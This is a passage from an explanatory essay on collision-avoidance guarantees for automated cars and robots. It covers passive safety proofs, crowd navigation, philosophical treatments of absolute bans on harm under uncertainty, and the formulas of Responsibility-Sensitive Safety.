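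To find the inevitable collision states, a computer would in principle take each state of the car, test every possible manoeuvre against the predicted motion of everything nearby, and mark the state if they all end in a collision. There are infinitely many manoeuvres, so a practical program might test only a few, such as braking in a straight line and swerving to either side. One that works is enough to show that a collision is not inevitable, but if none works, an untested manoeuvre still might, so forbidding the state can be overcautious. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations are either overcautious in this way or fail to give a proper guarantee.

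Researchers now often calculate a number for each state whose sign shows whether the vehicle can still avoid a collision. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, describes a function that calculates this number and can allow for obstacles that move in the worst possible way. Its method trains a model on solutions calculated in advance for representative environments, so that a robot can use the result while moving. Because the model only approximates these solutions, it may get the sign wrong for some states.

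### A pedestrian 15 metres ahead

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car on a street lined with parked vehicles, so that the car can brake but not swerve. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance in metres, with v in metres per second, is

d = 0.5v + v²/16

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car travels 6.9 metres before the brakes act and another 12.1 metres before it stops, for a total of 19 metres. It therefore hits the pedestrian 15 metres ahead at about 29 km/h. To stop in time, it would have to be travelling at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) or less. The impact speed is much higher than the 7 km/h difference because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres before it stops.

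A car with no reaction delay would have stopped in time from 50 km/h. Faster software and brakes therefore help, but they only shorten the distance within which the car cannot stop. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, a car at that speed cannot stop in time even if it reacts instantly.

With the original half-second delay, the car can drive at only about 10 km/h if it has to be able to stop for someone who emerges from between two parked vans 2 metres ahead. Since a child could be standing in any of the gaps, the car would have to drive that slowly along the whole street.

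This kind of caution is more practical where hiding places are further from the car's path. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) treats the space behind an obstruction as though it hid a road user who could have any position and speed within set limits. The planner chooses only paths that remain safe wherever this imaginary road user is. In three intersection scenarios with blocked views, the planner prevented every collision and kept the car moving at a reasonable speed.

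### The dilemma of prediction

The braking calculation covers a pedestrian whose position is known, but a planner also has to allow for where people might go next. In a later article for *ERCIM News*, Fraichard writes that he and his colleagues could design motions that never led to a collision, as long as they had an accurate model of the future. No such model exists for real traffic, and he describes two substitutes, each with a serious drawback.

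One approach is to assume that other people may do anything physically possible. The planner then works with each person's reachable set, meaning all the positions they could occupy at a given moment. For a pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s, the set is a circle with a radius of 3 metres after one second. A car needs 2.2 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and by then the radius is 6.7 metres, about the width of a two-lane street. Vehicles' reachable sets grow faster. A car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction could be up to 4 metres from its expected position after one second and 36 metres after three. Fraichard points out that eventually every position might be occupied, so the planner cannot find a safe path.

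The alternative is to give each possible position a probability. A pedestrian on the pavement will most likely stay there, so the car can drive past at a normal speed. But the pedestrian might still step out, so the planner can only minimise the risk of a collision, not guarantee that none will happen. Fraichard believed that most, if not all, self-driving vehicles worked this way.

Engineers can also shrink the reachable sets by excluding some physically possible movements. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, consider every movement by other road users that traffic rules permit, and no others. Their software checks each of the planner's intended paths and has a fallback ready if the path fails the check. *SanDRA* (2025) applies similar checks to driving decisions made by a large language model and calculates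 a fallback that ends in a state where the car will remain safe indefinitely.

Under this approach, the boxed-in car is safe in theory, because a neighbouring car that follows the rules will not drift into an occupied lane. If the neighbouring car drifts anyway, the guarantee does not cover the collision. The choice of which behaviour to assume is central to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

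Robots moving among pedestrians face the same dilemma at lower speeds. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) examines the freezing robot problem, in which a crowd becomes so complex that the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although people in the same position usually get through.

Trautman argues that predicting each person's movements more accurately is not enough, because a robot can freeze even if its predictions are exact. If several people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. They would probably move apart to let the robot through, but a planner that predicts each person separately cannot take this into account. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

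Trautman's solution was to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, assuming that each would make room for the other. He tested it in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology at busy times. In crowds approaching one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In this test, the more pessimistic predictions led to more danger because a robot that finds no way through may take abrupt evasive action.

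This result fits a suspicion Fraichard raised in 2007. He examined the collision-avoidance methods of several robots that had worked in crowded public places, including the museum guides Rhino and Minerva. Each method neglected at least one of his three requirements, and the one in Rhino and Minerva treated moving people as stationary. Yet the robots had no noticeable trouble with collisions. Fraichard conjectured that the visitors had been avoiding the robots, and that the robots might have hit people if the visitors had been blind. In Trautman's cafeteria, a planner based on the same method as Rhino's was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

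Robots using later methods freeze less often. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are likely to trap the robot and steers it around that zone. The paper reports more than 80% less freezing than earlier methods in challenging scenarios.

A car joining dense traffic depends on other drivers to make room. If it waits for a gap that no driver could close, it may wait for hours. If it moves out and expects the next driver to slow down, it will usually succeed, but avoiding a collision then depends partly on that driver.

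### Weaker guarantees that can be proved

Fraichard responds to the dilemma with the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." He recommends passive safety, which guarantees that if a collision happens, the vehicle is already at rest. (Car engineers also use the term for seat belts and airbags.) Passive safety does not require predicting where other people will go, and if every moving thing obeyed it, there would be no collisions, because at least one party to a collision must be moving.

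Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a broad class of robot controllers can keep this guarantee. They assume only that obstacles move continuously and never exceed a known speed V. The robot may always brake. It may speed up or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

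Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between its decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle could advance while the robot brakes. The rest covers the delay before the next decision, when the robot might still be accelerating. If the robot does not accelerate during the delay, the gap must exceed its stopping distance plus the distance an obstacle can travel in the time the robot takes to stop.

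Passive safety relies on others to avoid a robot that has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues warn that it allows a robot to "go kamikaze" by stopping where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. They therefore prove a stronger guarantee, passive friendly safety, under which the robot also leaves others enough room to stop. This guarantee requires an extra gap of V²/(2b′) + τV, where V is the obstacle's maximum speed, b′ is its weakest possible braking, and τ is its longest reaction time.

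The distances below are calculated from the formulas for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The calculations assume that there is a half-second delay with no acceleration, that all vehicles brake at 8 m/s², and that other vehicles travel at up to 50 km/h with drivers who react within one second.

| Guarantee | What the car ensures | What it assumes about others | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary object | They do not move | 19 m |
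| Passive safety | It is at rest in any collision | Top speed | 50 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It is at rest, and others have room to stop | Top speed, weakest braking and slowest reaction | 76 m |

Mitsch and colleagues checked their proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. To prove passive safety, they mainly had to show that a moving robot always has a gap greater than v²/2b + Vv/b. If this is true at the first decision and every permitted action keeps it true until the next, it is true for the whole journey. For passive friendly safety, they also had to prove that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time. The prover completed 85% of the steps automatically, and the researchers supplied the key conditions and simplified some of the arithmetic. Because the speeds and braking rates are symbols rather than fixed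 numbers, the proofs cover every robot that fits the model. In *SafeGuardPF*, Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016) proved passive safety for a simpler controller that reacts only to the nearest obstacle point, and ran it on a real wheeled robot.

Such a proof is much stronger than test drives, which can cover only the situations that happen to arise. But it applies only to its model, which does not cover a person who runs faster than V or a road too icy for the assumed braking. Mitsch and colleagues propose a monitor that repeatedly compares the robot's measurements with the model and triggers a safe response, such as stopping, if they disagree. On ice, the monitor could detect that the car was slowing too gently, but it might do so too late to prevent a collision while the car is still moving.

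The guarantee also limits a robot's speed, even though it only requires the robot to be at rest if something hits it. In one of their examples, a robot with obstacles 1.25 metres away can travel at up to 1.48 m/s if they are fixed, but only 0.77 m/s if they might move at 1 m/s. In a doorway, with obstacles 0.25 metres away, the limit drops from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. A more powerful robot with a longer delay between decisions cannot go through the door at all when the obstacles are faster.

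A car would have the same problem on an ordinary street. The formula ignores direction, so someone on the pavement counts as much as someone in the road. If a pedestrian 2 metres away might run at 3 m/s, the formula limits the car in the earlier examples to about 2 km/h. A calculation based on the car's actual path would be less strict, but it would still have to allow for people further along the pavement who might run into the road.

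For roads with lanes, Mitsch and colleagues suggest limiting the car's responsibility to what it can see. Under passive orientation safety, the car must be able to stop within its field of view and must avoid the obstacles there, but it is not at fault if something from outside this area hits it. This limit is sensible for a vehicle approaching from behind, which would otherwise force the car to stop. It is harder to accept for a child who runs out from behind a van. The 2018 method for blocked views makes the car responsible in that case by requiring it to plan for someone it cannot see.

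### When stopping is dangerous

On a motorway, a car can satisfy passive safety, which requires only that it be at rest when a collision happens, and still cause a serious crash. Suppose an automated car detects something it cannot identify just after a bend and stops in its lane. A driver behind, travelling at 110 km/h, comes round the bend and sees the stopped car from 60 metres away. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², the driver needs 89 metres to stop, and hits it at about 77 km/h.

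Passive friendly safety would forbid that stop if there were too little room behind the car. But the following driver controls that gap and can close it at any time, which may leave the car no permitted way to react to a hazard ahead. The car may be hit from behind if it brakes, or hit the hazard if it doesn't. Speeding up to restore the gap behind would shorten the one in front.

A rule for emergencies has to specify where the car may stop as well as when. Choosing where to stop has caused problems for driverless taxis in service. The hard shoulder is usually better than a live lane, but reaching it may mean driving several hundred metres with a fault or with an unidentified object nearby. The car is moving during that time, so it is guaranteed to be at rest in a collision only if it can still stop before anyone reaches it.

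## Why an absolute ban on harming breaks down under uncertainty

Whether a car stops in its lane or drives on to a safer place, someone may run into it or step in front of it. Every trip carries some chance of a death, and nobody knows in advance which trips will end in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. At that rate, a half-hour trip has about one chance in two million of a fatal accident.

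The rule "never harm a human" is an absolute ban, meaning that no benefit can override it, and it is stated without reference to the probability of harm. Philosophers disagree about what such a ban requires of people who cannot tell whether an act will break it. Most of their examples concern promises, trials and wars, but driving is the first example in Lee-Stronach's list of risky everyday acts in *Morality, Uncertainty*.

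### Three readings of the ban

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways to apply an absolute ban to an act that might break it. The strictest is to forbid every act with any chance of causing harm. This would forbid driving, and also parking on a hill, because the handbrake might fail. Huemer argues similarly that an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid everything, because anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten.

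The most lenient reading of the ban forbids only acts that are certain to cause harm. A car driving straight at a pedestrian at 50 km/h would not break it, because the pedestrian might jump clear or survive. The car's planner could then weigh the pedestrian's probable death against a few seconds of delay, which an absolute ban was supposed to prevent.

The remaining option is to make the ban absolute only above a threshold probability of harm, and to let a large enough benefit justify the act below it. Numerical safety targets for vehicles take a similar form. But someone has to choose the threshold, and Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be perfectly acceptable when a 28% chance is strictly forbidden.

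Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered a probability threshold that falls as the harm gets worse. An act would violate someone's rights if the probability of harm multiplied by its severity reached a fixed value. A car would then be allowed a higher probability of scratching a parked van than of killing a cyclist. Nozick saw that this does not fit the usual idea of a right, because stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A value low enough to forbid the theft would also forbid many ordinary risks, including most driving.

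### A thousand permitted manoeuvres

A threshold also runs into trouble when small risks add up. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and a car makes 1,000 manoeuvres, each with an independent risk of 0.9 in a million. Every manoeuvre is within the limit. The chance that at least one of them kills someone is

1 − (1 − 0.0000009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

That is about 9 in 10,000, or 900 times the limit. The rule permits each manoeuvre and forbids the drive that consists of them.

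A rule can reasonably permit two acts separately but not together. In an example from Huemer, cutting either the red wire or the blue wire defuses a bomb, but cutting both sets it off, because each cut changes what the other does. The car's manoeuvres don't affect each other, and the rule permits each of them whether or not the car performs the rest. Huemer argues that acts of this kind should also be permissible together, a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

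In software, the result also depends on what the programmer counts as one act. A lane change with a risk of 1.5 in a million breaks the limit. If the planner makes a new decision halfway through, it becomes two acts with a risk of about 0.75 in a million each, and both comply. A programmer could meet any limit by making the planner run more often. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* raises a similar objection to ignoring improbable outcomes. A firefighter worried about a change in the weather could divide it into many specific changes, each improbable enough to ignore.

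The best-known version of the problem comes from Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). As Tarsney retells it, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them by accident. You don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

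If the threshold is 10% and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, you should shoot the first and you should shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17%, so you must not shoot both. Jackson and Smith add that you might be able to hit both with one bullet. That single act would carry a 17% risk of killing an innocent person, so the threshold would forbid it but permit killing the same two skiers with two bullets.

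### Attempts to save the threshold

One response is to apply the limit to the combined risk of a series of acts. In the driving example, the car could then make one manoeuvre but not a second, because two would bring the risk to 1.8 in a million, which is over the limit. Huemer objects that this would prohibit any large activity, however careful. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, the combined risk of convicting an innocent person over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed it.

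It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If other people's acts count, the standard of proof in one trial depends on how many defendants other juries have convicted. If they don't, a juror who has served before may need stronger evidence than one who hasn't. A car company would have to choose whether to set the limit per trip, per car or per fleet. Whichever it chose, a car close to the limit would have to park, even if its next manoeuvre was no more dangerous than its first.

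*Moral Absolutism Defended* (Hawley 2008) and *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) replied to Jackson and Smith in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*. Tarsney lists both papers as defending a threshold, which commits them to drawing a line between acceptable and forbidden risks. *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* avoids the conflict over the skiers by applying the limit to each person separately. It assumes that the ban rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 9% risk of being shot while innocent, but nobody faces the combined 17% risk. Similarly, if the car makes its 1,000 manoeuvres near 1,000 different pedestrians, none of them faces a risk of more than 0.9 in a million.

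When the limit applies to each person's risk separately, the absolute ban no longer takes account of how many people an act will kill. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in one of two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A limit of 10% per person forbids the shooting but allows the second option, because each civilian's risk is only 10%, so he must destroy the city. The conflict also returns whenever the risks fall on the same person, such as a crossing guard whom the car passes 1,000 times.

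*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) describes a case in which driving to buy running shoes will release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Driving is plainly wrong in this case, even though each individual's risk is only about one in seven billion, which is below any plausible limit on risk per person. A large fleet of taxis is also almost certain to kill someone eventually while putting no particular person at much risk. Most people accept this in ordinary traffic, so traffic must differ from the virus in some way that a per-person limit does not capture.

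Tarsney tries to derive the threshold from a principle of rational choice: one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. If breaking an absolute duty is the worst possible result and keeping it is the best, then in the simplest cases the safe option is better under this principle once the risky one has at least a 50% chance of breaking the duty. But 50% is absurdly high for a duty not to kill. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not disregard a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter limits on other grounds.

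In the skier case, Tarsney judges each choice separately, even if one movement carries out two choices. You may therefore shoot both skiers with one bullet as long as you could have shot them individually. If you can only shoot both or neither, you must let the twenty victims die. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks an absolutist has to accept something at least as strange.

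His argument starts with someone who takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do it in a different place. One person may then do it a thousand times, or press a thousand buttons at once, or press a master button that does the same thing. The next step removes the separate buttons and leaves only the master button. At this point the chance of killing at least one innocent person is about 99.996%, and two more small steps lead to knowingly killing ten named people to save 10,000. An absolutist has to refuse one of these steps, and Tarsney would refuse the step that removes the separate buttons.

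An engineer at a car company who sets how closely a car may pass a cyclist makes one decision for the whole fleet and can't decide separately for each cyclist the cars will meet. On Tarsney's view, the risk threshold would seem to apply to the fleet's total risk, which would exceed any limit if the fleet were large enough.

### Risk as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks that killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of acts, rather than the same act with different probabilities of harm, and that each can have its own rule. For example, the rules could forbid killing, permit endangering people only for a very significant good, and permit trivial risks for small goods.

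In one of Tenenbaum's examples, a truck driver can save several days by crossing farmland where children often play but are too short for the driver to see from the cab. The driver must not cross, even to deliver food to people in a famine. At harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, the driver carrying the food should cross. For Tenenbaum, the lower probability of hitting a child matters because crossing the farmland is no longer an act of endangering children.

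Whether an act endangers someone depends on more than the probability of harm. Tenenbaum says he drives badly and shoots far worse, and suggests that someone might be more likely to die getting a lift from him than if he fired a few shots at them from ten metres away. Only the shooting counts as endangering them. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) also distinguishes risk based on probability from risk based on what is normal. A sudden brake failure on a well-maintained car would be abnormal, but a child running into the road outside a school would not, even if the two were equally improbable.

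Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible as a whole. In another example, an employee takes a dog to work in a building where one unidentified colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if the colleague got stuck in a lift with the dog. Taking the dog in the lift occasionally is fine, but if the employee becomes the lift operator, riding with the dog all day is a different act with a serious risk. Tenenbaum points out that people reason about their own safety the same way. Someone might sensibly cycle to one concert but decide against cycling the same route to work for ten years.

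Tenenbaum's account describes ordinary moral judgement well, but it loses the sharp boundary that a programmer needs. The line between trivial risk and endangerment is deliberately vague, and Tenenbaum gives no formula for when repeated acts become a different act. A planner still has to brake at some particular point, and that point becomes a threshold once somebody writes it into the software.

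### A fair system of risks

Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that exposing someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian is in danger from other people's cars, but can also drive, take a taxi or call an ambulance. Each passing car does not have to benefit the pedestrian directly, because the test applies to the whole practice rather than to single acts.

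This avoids the problem of the 1,000 manoeuvres, because the test applies to the system they belong to and not to each one separately. Driving to get running shoes while carrying the virus fails the test because nobody else gets anything in return for the risk. The test is harder to pass when the benefits and risks go to different people. If a company runs trials of automated taxis in a neighbourhood where it offers no rides, the residents take the risk while customers elsewhere get the service. The residents could reasonably ask for a share of the benefit, or for the trials to stop.

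Hansson's proposal does not directly determine whether an individual manoeuvre is acceptable. A fair traffic system still needs rules for manoeuvres, such as how closely a car may pass a cyclist, and the proposal does not supply them.

### Weighing duties by probability

Lazar weighs each duty in proportion to the chance of breaching it. If certainly causing a death has weight W, a probability p of causing one has weight p × W. Huemer also favours this approach, which Tenenbaum rejects. Lazar observes that drivers impose a low risk of serious harm on everyone they pass, often for something as trivial as a trip to buy chocolate.

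Suppose that causing a death carries a penalty of 100 million points and, as in the example of the parked van, each second of delay carries a penalty of one point. A manoeuvre with a 0.9 in a million risk of causing a death has an expected penalty of 90 points, so it is worthwhile if it saves more than 90 seconds. A thousand such manoeuvres have an expected penalty of 90,000 points and save more than 90,000 seconds. Both the expected penalties and the time saved add up across independent manoeuvres, so a series of them is justified whenever each one is.

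Lazar's version keeps much of the ethics of duty. The duty not to harm people can count for more than the duty to help them, and nobody has to make unlimited sacrifices for others. You also may not break a duty just to stop others from breaking it more often. But the ban on harming is no longer absolute. With the weights above, saving 100 million people slightly more than one second each would justify knowingly killing someone.

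Many people find that conclusion unacceptable. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) discusses the common view that you should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* explains why this view is hard to combine with probabilities. The headaches don't count if a patient is certain to die without treatment, but if the patient might survive anyway, they count in the outcomes where that happens, so their weight enters the calculation.

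### Infinite and lexical weight

A planner that treats a death as infinitely bad, in order to rule out such trades, cannot rank its options. Every available action has some chance of causing a death, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. Driving carefully past a school would therefore get the same score as driving into a crowd. Tarsney notes this problem for duties in general.

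A lexical ranking avoids the infinities. It ranks options by their risk of death and uses everything else only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Lee-Stronach proves that such a rule can be consistent where a fixed threshold cannot. He also acknowledges that it lets the slightest chance of doing right outweigh any amount of certain good.

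Suppose a 20-minute route has a risk of 1.000 in a million and a three-hour route has a risk of 0.999 in a million. Under the lexical rule, the car must take the three-hour route to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Two calculated risks almost never match exactly, so time, comfort and traffic law would hardly ever count. The choice would often depend on errors in the estimates, since no car can measure the danger of a route that precisely.

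Gerdes and Thornton's three laws also rank collisions strictly, but they avoid this result because most paths on an ordinary street have no predicted collision and therefore tie. If the planner ranked paths by probability of collision, the ties would disappear.

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, also reject infinite weight and suggest limiting the total value of trivial things. Suppose a death counts as a loss of a million points, and the total value of convenience can never exceed 900,000. No amount of convenience could then justify an action certain to kill someone. But a manoeuvre with a 0.9 in a million risk of death would have an expected loss of only 0.9 points, so saving one second could justify it.

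The limit causes problems for a fleet, though. A billion of these manoeuvres would cause about 900 deaths, a loss of 900 million points, while the convenience would still be worth at most 900,000. Each manoeuvre would be justified on its own but the billion together would not, which is the same conflict that the threshold produced. Lee-Stronach asks why one person's benefit should be worth less because other people benefit too. He answers that good results lose some or all of their value when someone gets them by doing wrong. This is more convincing for torture, his main example, than for saving time in traffic.

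### How hard to brake near a crossing

These rules give different answers even on a quiet street. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes an automated car that has to decide how hard to brake as it approaches a crossing where a pedestrian might step out. The figures below are invented, and the risk includes a driver behind running into the car.

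| Action | Chance of a death | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going at the same speed | 2.0 in a million | None |
| Slow down gently | 0.6 in a million | 3 seconds |
| Stop until the pedestrian has gone | 0.5 in a million | 60 seconds |

A ban on any chance of harm leaves the car with no permitted action. A ban only on harm that is certain to happen permits keeping speed, slowing down gently and waiting, so a planner that otherwise counts only delay keeps its speed. If the ban covers any risk above one in a million, the same planner slows down gently. A lexical rule, which puts any reduction in risk ahead of delay, makes the car wait a full minute to avoid a risk of one in ten million. If a death counts as 100 million points and each second of delay as one, the expected totals are 200 for keeping speed, 63 for slowing down gently and 110 for waiting, so the car slows down gently.

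Philosophers disagree about whether trolley cases can help with such choices. These cases are named after Philippa Foot's example of a runaway trolley whose driver can stay on course and kill five workers, or steer onto another track and kill one. In a common version for automated vehicles, the car can hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The outcomes in these cases are certain, whereas the car at the crossing can't reliably predict what the pedestrian will do. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, whom Keeling quotes, call reasoning about risk "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes".

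Keeling also answers several objections from Johannes Himmelreich. Himmelreich argues that a car travelling slowly enough to choose between victims will rarely have to, and that one travelling fast may not have enough control to choose. He also objects that cars increasingly use learned networks that do not follow written rules, and that society has to compromise on how cars should behave because people disagree about morality.

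Keeling replies that we can learn what matters morally from trolley cases even if no car ever encounters one, much as physicists learn about real gases by studying an ideal gas, which does not exist. In one example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An automated car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person to save many. Most people would presumably allow the car to brake, which suggests that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Keeling concedes that trolley cases are a poor basis for a car's instructions, because the car cannot be certain how many people a crash will involve or how likely each is to survive.

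A trolley case might help an engineer decide whether a death caused by braking at the crossing should count the same as the death of a pedestrian the car hits, but it can't show how likely the pedestrian is to step out. Keeling's defence of such cases also assumes that we can judge how bad each outcome is first and add the probabilities afterwards, which Tenenbaum denies. If he is right, driving too fast towards someone who may step out is wrong because it endangers them, and a case with a known outcome omits that wrong.

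## Never causing a crash: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

It may be possible to guarantee that an automated car never causes a crash, although another driver may still run into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at Mobileye in 2017, is the most developed rule with this aim. It also requires the car to compensate for the reasonable mistakes of other road users.

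They describe RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's acts could hurt others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case, and their standards change over time. Drivers cannot prepare for everything their neighbours could physically do, so they prepare for the worst that others might reasonably do. RSS turns those unspoken assumptions into numbers. It starts from five common-sense rules, paraphrased here:

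1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Leave other vehicles enough room when moving into their path.
3. Do not insist on priority if another road user fails to yield.
4. Take extra care wherever something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The fifth rule restores part of Asimov's inaction clause, which Gerdes and Thornton had dropped. The rule covers only crashes that would involve the car itself, so the car still has no duty to shield a fallen cyclist from a lorry.

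### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. The front driver suddenly brakes as hard as RSS allows for. The rear car needs a moment to respond and, at worst, is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision even in this case:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

The symbols are:

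- v, the rear car's speed, and u, the front car's speed
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b, the least braking the rear car must then apply
- B, the hardest braking the front car may apply.

If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

The formula comes from comparing where the two cars stop. During the response time, the rear car travels vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at rate b and travels another (v + aρ)²/(2b) before it stops. The front car travels u²/(2B) before it stops. The initial gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's.

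Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as b is smaller than B. If the front car is faster at first, the gap grows until the speeds are equal. After that, the front car slows more quickly than the rear car, so the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or when both cars have stopped.

If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the safe distance between them depends on how the rear car responds and how hard each car brakes. In this example, the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 3 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 metres while responding, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 43 metres. Mobileye's *Responsibility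 Sensitive Safety* offers the "two-second rule" for human drivers as the everyday equivalent, which gives a similar 40 metres at this speed.

If the front car's braking has no limit, the last term disappears and the distance rises to about 68 metres. The rear car must then treat every vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow that way.

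If two cars approach each other in one lane, the safe distance between them is the sum of their stopping distances. With the same figures, each needs 68 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 136 metres. RSS requires both cars to brake, and can require the one travelling the wrong way to brake harder.

### Dangerous situations and proper responses

Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance, and the rear car must then make a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops and the gap is still unsafe, it must not set off.

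The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than B. It does not have to speed up for a vehicle close behind, because that could conflict with its duty to brake for something ahead. Passive friendly safety, which requires a robot to leave others room to stop, led to this conflict on the motorway. In RSS, every proper response is a limit on the car's own acceleration along or across its lane. The software can therefore work out the response to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit.

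On a road with several lanes, RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting. The distance is safe if they end up at least a small margin apart. The margin is needed because no car holds a perfectly straight line. With illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for the response time, 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration, 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking and 10 centimetres for the margin, two cars that are holding their lanes need 16 centimetres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.4 metres.

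Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise, and a car directly behind another is always too close sideways. RSS therefore treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. If a car drifts over from the next lane, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so that car must stop drifting and its neighbour must not drift towards it. If a car brakes in front of a follower, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, so the follower must brake. RSS holds a driver responsible for a crash if that driver failed to make the proper response.

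### Right of way and pedestrians

Where two routes cross, one usually has priority. Under RSS, the situation is safe if the car without priority can still stop before entering the other's path. A car on the main road can therefore pass a side road at normal speed while another car waits there.

Having the right of way does not permit a car to hit someone. For example, if a driver is stuck in the middle of a junction after running a red light, a car that arrives on green with enough room to stop must brake.

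The same ideas apply to pedestrians, but the numbers differ and priority depends on the road. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority. For a person standing in the road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s², followed by equally strong braking. The person moves 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. Passive safety is far stricter and limits a car to about 2 km/h when a pedestrian who might run is 2 metres away. RSS permits higher speeds because it assumes the pedestrian will also react and stop.

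The car may have priority on a road with a pavement, or at a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light. When it does, it can assume that people will stay on the pavement. It must brake if someone steps out farther away than the safe distance, but under RSS it is not responsible for hitting someone who steps out closer than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that at such a crossing the car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian".

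In the earlier example, a pedestrian stepped out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car hit them at 29 km/h despite braking hard. RSS can allow that crash wherever the car has priority. Assuming that the pedestrian will wait is reasonable for an adult at a red light but less so for a child with a ball. Mobileye gives a crowded school drop-off zone, where children may behave unpredictably, as an example of a place that needs extra caution.

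### Road users the car cannot see

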